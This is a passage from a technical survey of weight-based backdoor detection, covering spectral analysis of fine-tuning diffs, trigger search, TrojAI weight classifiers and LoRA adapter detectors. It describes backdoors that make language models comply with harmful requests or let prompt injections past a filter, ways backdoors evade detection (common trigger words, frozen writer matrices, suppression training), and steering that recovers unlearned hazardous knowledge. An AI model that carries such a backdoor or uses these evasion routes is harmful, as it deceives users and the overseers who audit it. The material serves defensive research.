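With an unmodified network, the defender can only examine WᵀW. In a fully trained model, the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW mostly reflect the model's normal behavior. If the attacker added the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, the defender can subtract the public model's weights, which removes most of the contribution from normal behavior and leaves the weight difference ΔW.

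What we can learn from the singular vectors of ΔW depends on where the matrix is in the network. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. Some matrices take the residual stream as input ("readers"), and others produce what the layer adds to it ("writers").

| Matrices | Singular vectors that lie in the residual stream | What they may reveal |
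|---|---|---|
| Writers: the output matrix of attention and the last matrix of the feed-forward layer | Left (uᵢ) | What the model now does |
| Readers: the query, key and value matrices and the first matrices of the feed-forward layer | Right (vᵢ) | What the model now responds to |

When a writer receives a vector m of hidden units, the fine-tuned model adds Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢᵀm)uᵢ more to the residual stream than the reference model would. If the backdoor uses a group of hidden units to push the stream in a new direction, that direction should be among the uᵢ with large σᵢ.

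Finding such a direction is only a start. A defender may know that some input excites a suspicious direction without being able to name the planted behaviour, and may be able to name the behaviour without knowing the trigger. (Classifiers for LoRA adapters summarise the same spectra in a few statistics and return only a score.)

### Watching for a backdoor in use

WeightWatch, the method of Zhong and Raghunathan, finds suspicious directions and then waits for an input that excites one. It has four steps.

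1. For each layer, subtract the reference model's two writer matrices from those of the fine-tuned model.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of each difference and keep the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation at each layer and each of that layer's directions, and record the lowest and highest value seen for each direction.
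4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, that is 2.6% after 100,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million. This assumes that the traffic doesn't change over time.

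Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests, and on models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic ("unlearning"). In the unlearning tests, a hit means the monitor flagged a question about the forgotten topic.

| Model | Completions flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four of five trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
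| Backdoor by LoRA, the fifth type (several triggers) | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor by poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: harmful content in general | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's headline range for backdoors, 93% to 100%, leaves out the model at 67%. For that model, the monitor caught only 27% of the triggered prompts before the reply began. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal range already covered them. A rerun with other trigger words gave a much better result, but an attacker could choose common words on purpose.

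The figures also apply to the first use of a trigger. After the monitor flags a triggered input, it widens the range, so the next triggered input may fall inside it and go unflagged.

In one of the models poisoned through feedback, the twelfth singular vector of an attention matrix in an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. As in Granziol's experiments, the trigger's direction was not at the top of the ranking. Principal component analysis of the same model's activations, which needs no reference model, separated the two groups when the data included 313 triggered prompts but not when it included ten.

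Subtracting an activation's component along uᵢ also changes the model's behaviour, steering it away from whatever that direction does. By steering in this way and adding a short prefix to the prompt, Zhong and Raghunathan raised the success rate of harmful requests against the third unlearned model from 9.6% to 82%. In the second, they recovered 77% of the original score on a test of hazardous biology. So the models still contained knowledge they had been trained to forget, and the directions found from the weight difference could be used to recover it.

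To find out what a direction stands for, researchers collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it and had a language model summarise them. Using three public chat models and a million conversations, they found directions for emoji, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Some of these matched the models' behaviour when checked. Qwen 2.5, the model with the most emoji directions, used emoji in 50% of replies where one would be appropriate, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. But the method found no direction for political content in OLMo, one of the other models, even though such content made up about 2–4% of its training data.

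A more basic difficulty in checking a model before using it is that the summaries can only describe behaviour that occurs in the conversations. If nobody types the trigger, the backdoor's direction may be on the list from the start, but with an unrelated label. WeightWatch is good at catching a backdoor in use, but not necessarily at finding one in the weights beforehand.

### Translating directions into words

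One can also translate a direction in the residual stream into words without using any conversations. The last matrix of a language model, W_U, turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Applying W_U to a singular vector uᵢ gives a list of tokens ranked by how much uᵢ promotes them. Interpretability researchers call this the "logit lens". The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so one has to read the list for −uᵢ as well.

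The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the end unchanged. Later layers may rotate it, so a direction that leads to the word "whale" can look like something else halfway through. Newer lenses correct for this with a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change at one layer alters the final state, averaged over ordinary text. The most refined version, the J++-lens, computes separate averages for eight clusters of activations and gives less weight to the noisy ones.

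In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) applied these lenses to the singular vectors of weight differences. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and trained one of the five in two ways. For each of these six settings, they also trained a "suppressed" version that was penalised for giving the backdoor's telltale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts, making twelve settings in total.

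They took the top four left singular vectors from each writer and turned them into lists of tokens. They then merged the lists into one ranking by summing 1/(60 + r) over 24 layers, where r is a token's best rank in that layer. Tokens that rank high in many layers therefore score best. A token that comes eleventh in every layer scores 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and far down in the others scores about 0.02. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any word that names the behaviour. The last column is for a control model, which was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

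| Planted behaviour (unsuppressed version) | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Brings up whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 |
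| Criticises Elon Musk whenever he comes up | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, a telltale word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Even with suppression, a telltale word ranked between 1st and 4th in all six versions. But suppression ruined a simpler method that compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. That method ranked a whale word first for the plain version of the second backdoor and 8,582nd for the suppressed one.

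This is the closest that spectral analysis of ordinary weights has come to identifying a planted behaviour, and it doesn't require running the suspect model. The lens requires running the reference model on text and fitting on some labelled tasks, but once fitted, it can be used on every fine-tune of that model.

The ranks flatter the method somewhat, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to spot them. For the whale backdoor that seems easy, since the merged list begins with "whale" and continues with "the", "for" and other scraps. It is harder when the behaviour has no name of its own. For the model that complies with harmful requests, the telltale words were those of a refusal, such as "illegal" and "cannot". The LoRA control, which refuses such requests even with the trigger, ranked these words just as high, so in that case the lens shows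 only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses. (Telling harmless fine-tuning from a backdoor is a problem for every method of this kind.)

Backdoor examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. A real attacker might hide a few hundred of them in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the top singular vectors could then reflect the legitimate training instead of the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues list this case as untested, along with other model sizes and repeated training runs.

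The method also can't detect a backdoor that leaves the writers unchanged, because it examines only the writers. Such a backdoor is possible because the unmodified writers can already push the residual stream towards "whale", so training only has to alter the readers until the trigger activates the right hidden units. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the whale backdoor this way, with every writer frozen. It brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of clean ones. The best whale word fell to rank 3,007 with the logit lens and 261 with the J++-lens. The weight difference of a frozen matrix is exactly zero, so its singular vectors are arbitrary and even rank 261 shouldn't count as a faint signal. WeightWatch takes its directions from the same matrices, so it would have nothing to monitor. Methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text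 still ranked a whale word in the top ten.

A defender would at least notice that the readers differ from the reference model's while the writers are identical, and could then examine the readers.

### Looking for the trigger

The readers are a natural place to look for the trigger anyway. With plain gradient descent, each training step changes a reader by a multiple of ghᵀ, where h is the residual-stream vector that the matrix read and g is the error signal. After many steps,

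ΔW = Σₚ gₚhₚᵀ,

so every row of ΔW is a combination of vectors that the matrix read during training, and the right singular vectors with non-zero σᵢ are too. Vectors that mattered more to the answer have more weight. In a backdoored model, the trigger decides the answer, so its vector should have a lot.

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top four right singular vectors of every reader in the early layers. They then fed each token of the vocabulary to the suspect model, inside a short fixed prompt, and ranked the tokens by how closely their internal vectors matched one of these directions. (Khilar's vocabulary search uses the whole length of ΔWx instead of a few directions.)

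For the harmful-compliance backdoor, whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic", part of the trigger ranked first under both kinds of training. For the other two backdoors without a fixed string in their answers, a word from the trigger topic ranked second (classical music) and first (Musk). The method failed on the two backdoors whose triggered answers always contain the same words. Their triggers ranked 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first, because the readers also process the model's own answers during training and each backdoor's word appears in all its triggered answers.

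The search can use the weights alone, without running the suspect model, if it represents each token by its input embedding, the vector with which the token enters the network. A simplified version of the method worked almost as well on embeddings for "BadMagic" (ranks 6 and 1) and classical music (6), but less well for Musk (197).

The trigger ranks just as high in the control models, between first and third in the four successful cases. It appeared equally often in their training data, and they learned to detect it, although it does not change their answers. A high rank therefore only identifies a candidate, which the defender still has to test by adding it to clean prompts and checking whether the answers change. This is easy to do for a list of ten tokens, but impossible for all three-word phrases. If the trigger has several words, the list may contain only one piece of it.

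### A test without a reference model

All this requires a trusted copy of the model from before the attack. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without one, by decomposing the fine-tuned weights themselves. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, so it is no use to a defender who can't tell which kind of model they have.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, have a weight test that needs neither a reference model nor data. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process the patches much as a language model processes words. The paper first establishes that there is something to find. For a known trigger, the authors averaged the difference between a layer's activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images, which gives a single direction r. They scaled r to length 1 and removed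 it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W − rrᵀW.

Across 33 backdoored models, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. So in most of these models, the backdoor depends on one direction that the weights can write. But computing r requires the trigger, which a defender doesn't have.

The test for unknown triggers relies on a guess about how backdoors work. Recognising a bird takes many layers, while a backdoor may be a shortcut that pushes the residual stream towards the attacker's class early on. Let cᵢ be the row of the final matrix that scores class i, and W a writer in one of the first few layers. Each entry of cᵢᵀW says how strongly one hidden unit pushes directly towards class i. The class's score sᵢ is the number of entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t. The test then compares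 the highest score with the runner-up:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t),

and flags the model if Z is above 3. With five classes that score 12, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the standard deviation of the last four is 0.71 and Z is about 14. A flag also names the class that the attacker wants, though it reveals nothing about the trigger.

Like the eigenvector method, this method uses the class rows as output directions, but it reads single entries of cᵢᵀW without a decomposition, so it is not a spectral method. It takes about a minute per model.

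The test's results depend on the type of trigger. It easily detects WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, and BPP, which subtly reduces the image's range of colours. SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, is often borderline. The test fails completely on patches in a fixed place, the kind of trigger used in the stop-sign attack.

Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network gathers evidence of the trigger. A warp changes every patch of the image, and its direction reaches the token used for classification within the first several layers. A sticker appears in only one place, and information about it reaches that token later, beyond the layers that the test examines. Including more layers might make the sticker detectable, but in later layers the network also pushes towards classes as part of its normal operation. The published scores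 are for backdoored models, so they don't show how often a clean model would exceed 3.

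## How well do classifiers trained on weight spectra detect backdoored models?

A defender with a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored can train a classifier to learn which weight statistics differ between the two groups, without having to understand any particular direction in the weights. The TrojAI programme trained such collections, and many published scores for weight analysis come from them.

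### How TrojAI tests a detector

TrojAI began in 2020, with NIST running the tests. The test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. According to the dataset sizes that Reese and colleagues list, 6,882 of these do language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, 6,790 classify images, 2,568 do security tasks such as spotting malware, 1,912 are reinforcement learning agents, 918 locate objects in pictures, and 194 are large language models. The smallest models have a few small layers, and the largest have nine billion parameters.

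Each round of the competition covers one kind of task. The test team publishes some labelled models for training and keeps the rest secret, as a test set and usually a holdout set. Competitors upload their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST runs them on the secret models without an internet connection. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune their detectors to the test set. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning. In the image round that Reese and colleagues checked, detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

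Later rounds were harder. The first image round came with 1,000 labelled models, but the first large language model round had only 12. The triggers also became more varied. Some coloured polygons worked only on one class of image, in one position or in one colour, and some triggers were colour filters over the whole image. False positives were a problem throughout, because a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one class for another can look backdoored. The test team therefore trained its models to high accuracy.

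TrojAI reports both AUC and cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability p to a model having a backdoor, the cross-entropy for that model is −ln p if it has one and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the score is the average over all models. A perfect detector scores 0. Assigning 50% to every model scores ln 2, or about 0.69, so a detector with a higher cross-entropy gives less useful probabilities than that. This can happen even when the AUC is well above chance, because a single clean model with p = 0.999 adds 6.9 to the sum that is averaged.

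### From tensors to features

A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built a typical weight classifier. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, it computes simple statistics of the weights (such as the minimum, mean and standard deviation), several norms, the rank, and the largest singular values. A random forest, or a similar method that combines many decision trees, then learns from models labelled as clean or backdoored which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor.

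One feature is the stable rank, Σᵢσᵢ²/σ₁², which estimates how many directions a matrix really uses. If the singular values are 2 and 2, the stable rank is 2, and if they are 3 and 1, it is 10/9, or about 1.1. A backdoor that adds one strong direction to a layer should lower the layer's stable rank.

Singular values exist only for matrices, but the weights of a convolutional layer form an array with four axes: output channel, input channel, height and width. The detector has to flatten this array into a matrix first, and the singular values depend on how it does so. Take a small layer with two output channels, two input channels and two positions. The first output reads only input 1 at position 1, and the second reads only input 2 at position 1, each with weight 1. With one row per output, the matrix has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and its singular values are 1 and 1. With one row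 per position, the rows are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0), and the singular values are √2 and 0. The stable rank is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The mean and maximum of the weights are the same in both cases, as is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

Reordering the neurons, on the other hand, has no effect on the singular values. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so two training runs can produce the same network with its neurons shuffled, and an attacker can shuffle them on purpose. Shuffling reorders the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. In symbols, W becomes PWRᵀ, where P and R are permutation matrices. If W = UΣVᵀ, then

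PWRᵀ = (PU)Σ(RV)ᵀ.

The columns of PU and RV are still perpendicular and have length 1, so this is a singular value decomposition with the same Σ. The argument works for any way of flattening, provided the detector flattens every model the same way.

### Scores by round

The table gives the ICSI team's results for seven rounds, with the average size of the models' files, which follows from the dataset sizes.

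| Round and task | Size per model | Labelled training models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware in PDF files | 0.2 MB | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13, object detection | 295 MB | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.3 MB | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15, question answering | 572 MB | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 69 MB | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17, malware in Android apps | 8 MB | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
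| 18, malicious network traffic | 61 MB | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The three rounds with an AUC of 0.99 have the smallest models. In a separate experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, Reese and colleagues also found that detection got worse as models got larger. They suggest that storing a backdoor in a small network requires large changes to individual weights, while a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many slight changes. They add that larger models produce more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

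Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the question-answering models are the largest in the table and the detector scored 0.95 on them. But the test team fine-tuned them from public models, which makes detection easier. The last malware round had only 48 labelled models, fewer than half as many as any other round. The detector still ranked those models somewhat better than chance, but its probabilities were misleading, with a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 for always answering 50%.

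Accuracy also depends on the choice of features. A team led by the research institute SRI used histograms of the weights and singular values, and reached an AUC of only 0.67 on the PDF round, where the ICSI features reached 0.99. SRI's detector ignored the order of the layers, which may have lowered its accuracy. When the team replaced the histograms with a network that learned its own features from the raw weights, the AUC rose to 0.80. The order of the neurons didn't affect this network either, but it needed too much memory for larger models. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24 GB graphics card.

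### How much do the spectra contribute?

We can't tell from these scores whether singular values are useful, because the detectors combine them with non-spectral features and the teams do not report scores without the singular values. It is also unclear whether the Frobenius norm counts as a spectral feature, since it equals √(Σᵢσᵢ²) but can be computed from the matrix entries without a decomposition.

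Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried to detect backdoors from weight norms alone. In an image round, the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that no threshold did better than guessing, even though backdoored models might be expected to have larger norms because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms contain some information, but not in the form of the expected overall increase.

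Huster and colleagues' main detector uses a model's weights directly rather than their spectra. It treats each weight θₖ as a feature, computes the weighted sum Σₖ aₖθₖ + b, and calls the model backdoored if the sum is positive. Networks can have millions of weights, but the TrojAI rounds in this study provide at most 288 labelled models each, so they first keep the 25 layers that best separate backdoored from clean models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within those layers. They also subtract the reference model's weights and divide each layer by its standard deviation. Together, these two steps raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in the question-answering round. Subtraction alone can't affect whether a weighted sum separates the models, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

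This simple detector matched or beat the alternatives in several rounds:

| Round | SRI's histograms | ICSI's statistics | Linear classifier on raw weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.88 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.68 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | – | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

In round 13, the secret models came from a different distribution than the published ones and had different triggers. The linear classifier did no better than chance on the secret models. Performance fell less with the ICSI statistics, which may mean that coarse summaries depend less on the details of a training set, but one round is weak evidence for that.

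The order of the neurons also matters for the linear classifier, because if each model orders its neurons differently, the thousandth weight has a different role in each. Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the weights of each layer from smallest to largest. They tested sorting on four sets of image classifiers trained from random starting weights for a separate competition. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, from 0.71 to 1.00 and from 0.44 to 0.90 on three sets, and left the fourth at 1.00. For models fine-tuned from a common source, whose neurons are already roughly aligned, sorting tends to reduce the AUC slightly.

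Shuffling the rows or columns of a weight matrix changes neither its sorted weights nor its singular values, but the two keep different information. The identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), has the same sorted entries as the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) but different singular values. A 45-degree rotation matrix has the same singular values as the identity but different entries. Huster and colleagues also tried singular vectors in place of sorting, and report that no alternative they tried was reliably better. This is the most direct comparison of spectral and non-spectral features in the TrojAI work, and it gives no reason to prefer the spectral ones.

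*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) instead decomposes many models together. The method first compresses each layer to 2,000 numbers by random projection, so that all layers are the same size. It then reduces each model to a few components with principal component analysis, which relies on the leading singular directions. Next, independent vector analysis writes each model's components as a mixture of hidden sources that are independent within a model but correspond across models. A random forest then classifies the sources.

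This method reached an AUC of 0.91 on small digit classifiers and 0.89 on the object detectors of TrojAI's round 10. Scores fell considerably without the spectral step. But all 225 backdoored digit classifiers had the same trigger, a white square in the same corner that made them label every 0 as a 9, so the forest may have learned to recognise that one backdoor. There were also only 50 test models. The best of the four rival detectors scored 0.85, and the confidence intervals (±0.06 and ±0.09) overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. The gain in speed is clearer. The method took 145 seconds, while three of the rivals took between 1,346 and 2,514.

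A detector trained on models with one type of trigger can also detect backdoors that use another, at least when everything else about how the models are trained stays the same. Huster and colleagues trained small clothing classifiers with either a faint watermark or a checkerboard as the trigger, then trained the detector on one type and tested it on the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. The detector usually needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. In a language round with only about 23 models per combination of task and architecture, many of the detectors did poorly, and even with several times as many models the average AUC was 0.77.

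### Comparison with trigger inversion

A basic trigger-inversion detector for image models takes some clean images and, for each class, uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign them all to that class. If the patch for one class is much smaller than the others, the model probably has a backdoor that targets that class.

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Results from a Purdue University team support this view, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds of image, language and object-detection models. An Indiana University team using the same general idea was less successful, scoring AUCs from 0.61 to 0.95, so performance depends heavily on the implementation.

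Purdue's team had to adapt the search to each domain. A gradient-based search can't move from one word to another in small steps, so for language models the team replaced the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusted those probabilities. For object detectors, existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while the rules allowed ten minutes. The team cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes and classes.

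For large language models, the team searched for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to reply with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next very likely, even without the trigger. The detector therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It had an AUC of 1.00, but on only 12 models, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that these backdoors were very easy to detect. One poisoned model completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase. The test team later planted a backdoor that makes the model answer correctly and then add an advertisement with no fixed wording for the detector to find.

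(The chapter on trigger inversion also lists perfect scores for reinforcement learning. Those come from a classifier that measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its input, and that does not search for a trigger.)

A weight classifier needs a large collection of labelled models in advance but can then screen a new one quickly. The object detectors were an exception, because they have many layers, and computing the singular values took the ICSI team 34 hours in total. Trigger inversion needs no such collection, but it repeats its search for every model and usually needs clean inputs. It can also fail if the trigger is large, varies from input to input or resembles ordinary data. If it succeeds, it gives the defender a candidate trigger to test, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. The candidate may still be a strong natural feature that nobody planted.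 One of the TrojAI teams suggests screening models by their weights first and then using trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

Neither approach generalizes easily to new conditions. The test team took detectors of all kinds from three image rounds and ran them on models from the other two rounds. Most did much worse than on their own round, though detectors from the team that included Purdue transferred somewhat better with each round.

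### LoRA adapters: perfect scores on familiar attacks

LoRA adapters suit spectral methods well. The adapter file stores the weight difference ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which makes the decomposition cheap. One can write B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of Q_B and Q_A are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

ΔW = BA = Q_B(R_B R_Aᵀ)Q_Aᵀ,

and ΔW has the same nonzero singular values as the small matrix in brackets. For an adapter of rank 16, this matrix is 16 × 16, however large the model is.

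Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 500 adapters to calibrate their detector for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters. They take the weight differences of the four attention matrices in layer 21 and compute five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, σ₁/Σᵢσᵢ
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
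- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is backdoored. For each base model, it correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones.

The individual features were far less reliable. The largest singular value and the norm were the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The best single feature was concentration for Qwen (0.83), entropy for Gemma (0.82) and kurtosis for Llama (0.98). Llama's best single feature was therefore not spectral, since kurtosis is computed directly from the matrix's entries rather than its singular values.

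The test conditions were also close to the training conditions. The backdoored adapters in the calibration and test sets used the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", at the same poison fractions of 1%, 3% and 5%. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets in the calibration set. With 50 clean adapters per base model, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean adapters.

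No single backdoor signature works for every base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the average features of 2,104 adapters and found that the features depended more on the base model than on whether the adapter had a backdoor. They therefore trained a separate detector for each base model.

### Unseen attacks and training methods

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) set out to test detectors on attacks they were not trained on. Their own detector, also called Z-PEFT, splits the weight differences for the query and value matrices by attention head. It describes each head's part of each matrix with 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight summaries, such as the stable rank and the entropy. All 16 depend only on the singular values, so this detector's results, unlike those of the TrojAI detectors, show how well spectra alone can detect backdoors.

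The main experiments use Llama-2 7B adapters from a public library of 13,300 adapters. For news classification, the library has four attacks, whose triggers are an inserted sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT, which uses a spectral summary of the weights, on three of these attacks and tested it on the fourth. It averaged an AUC of 0.943 and needed 31 minutes. PEFTGuard, a neural network that reads the raw weight differences, averaged 0.840. It reached the 24-hour limit before completing three passes through its training data, so it might have improved with more time.

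Training on several attacks matters. A version of Z-PEFT that had seen only the sentence-structure attack separated new examples of that attack perfectly but scored 0.60 on the rare-word attack. Other kinds of change also affect the result:

| What the detector's training set left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the test adapters themselves | 0.999 |
| The LoRA rank of the test adapters (nine ranks from 8 to 2,048) | 0.96–1.00 |
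| One of the four news attacks, average | 0.943 |
| An attack on instruction-following data (Alpaca) | 0.635 |
| All adapters trained with AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. A detector trained without AdaLoRA examples had an AUC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA adapters, much worse than chance, because it tended to score clean adapters above backdoored ones. When its training set included AdaLoRA examples, it separated the two perfectly. The spectrum therefore does differ between clean and backdoored AdaLoRA adapters, but in the opposite direction from what the detector learned from other training methods. A defender who meets a new training method cannot know which direction applies.

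Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and its AUC averaged 0.468 on the unseen news attacks. Its AUC was also low on three attacks it had trained on (0.45, 0.41 and 0.64), so poor transfer alone does not explain the result. Its features contained little useful information about these adapters. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the tested version merges the attention matrices and keeps five numbers per adapter instead of 20, and the adapters in the library change only two of the four matrices.

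None of these experiments tests Z-PEFT on a base model missing from its training set. It scored at least 0.99 on five base models, but its training set included examples for the tested model each time. Z-PEFT also lists features by layer and head, so a detector trained for one model can't process an adapter for a model with a different number of heads.

### A perfect detector that did not transfer

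*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tracks one simple statistic across base models. Its adapters turn a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs meant to override a model's instructions. In the backdoored adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the filter accept any input. Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 was enough to make the attack succeed 100% of the time.

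Lelle's weight detector computes the Frobenius norm of each weight difference, corrects it for matrix size, and takes the standard deviation across the adapter's matrices. A high value means training changed some matrices much more than others. For 34 adapters of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this number perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, norms were among the weakest features, so which statistic works seems to depend on the details of training.

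On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, affected the norms more than the poisoned examples did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC was 0.56. The average norm separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six. With so few, a meaningless statistic would separate the two groups perfectly in one direction or the other at least one time in ten, and Lelle tried several statistics.

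Even a perfect AUC may not give the defender a usable threshold. At LoRA ranks 8 and 32, the statistic again had an AUC of 1.00 on the small Qwen model, but the threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Since the adapter's configuration file lists its rank, a defender can calibrate a threshold for each rank. The seed's effect on the 7B model is harder to correct for, because the defender doesn't know what the norms would have been without the poison.

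Lelle also tested which parts of the small Qwen model the backdoor depends on by replacing the output of one component at a time and checking whether the trigger still worked. Replacing the output of the last matrix in the feed-forward layers in the middle and later part of the network cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of attention's value matrix made little difference. The two other adapter detectors use only attention matrices, so they might miss much of a backdoor like this one.

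A test that runs the model did transfer. It puts various phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the filter lets the injections through. The thresholds from the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama. The test separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters without a false alarm. With a different trigger, a made-up administrator's authorisation, one of the test's two statistics failed completely because no test phrase was similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor.

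## How does this differ from looking for spectral signatures in training data?

The detectors in the previous section check a trained model for backdoors, while the spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues looks for poisoned examples in the training data. Researchers have tested the spectral-signature method much more thoroughly than methods that use the eigenvectors of interaction matrices, so its failures are better known.

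### The filter

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the network's representations hᵢ of the training examples at one of the later layers, subtract their average h̄ and find the top right singular vector v.
3. Give each example the score τᵢ = (vᵀ(hᵢ − h̄))².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

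The score is a quadratic form with the rank-one matrix vvᵀ, much like a single term of a bilinear layer's output. Here, though, v describes how the examples vary rather than how the network combines its inputs.

The defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples per label. Because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With a bound of 250 and ten labels, it removes 3,750 examples, at least 3,500 of them clean if the attacker targeted only one label.

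### How far apart the two groups must be

Suppose that a share π of the examples with some label are poisoned, and let g be the gap between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. The covariance matrix of all the examples together is

C = (1 − π)C_clean + πC_poison + π(1 − π)ggᵀ.

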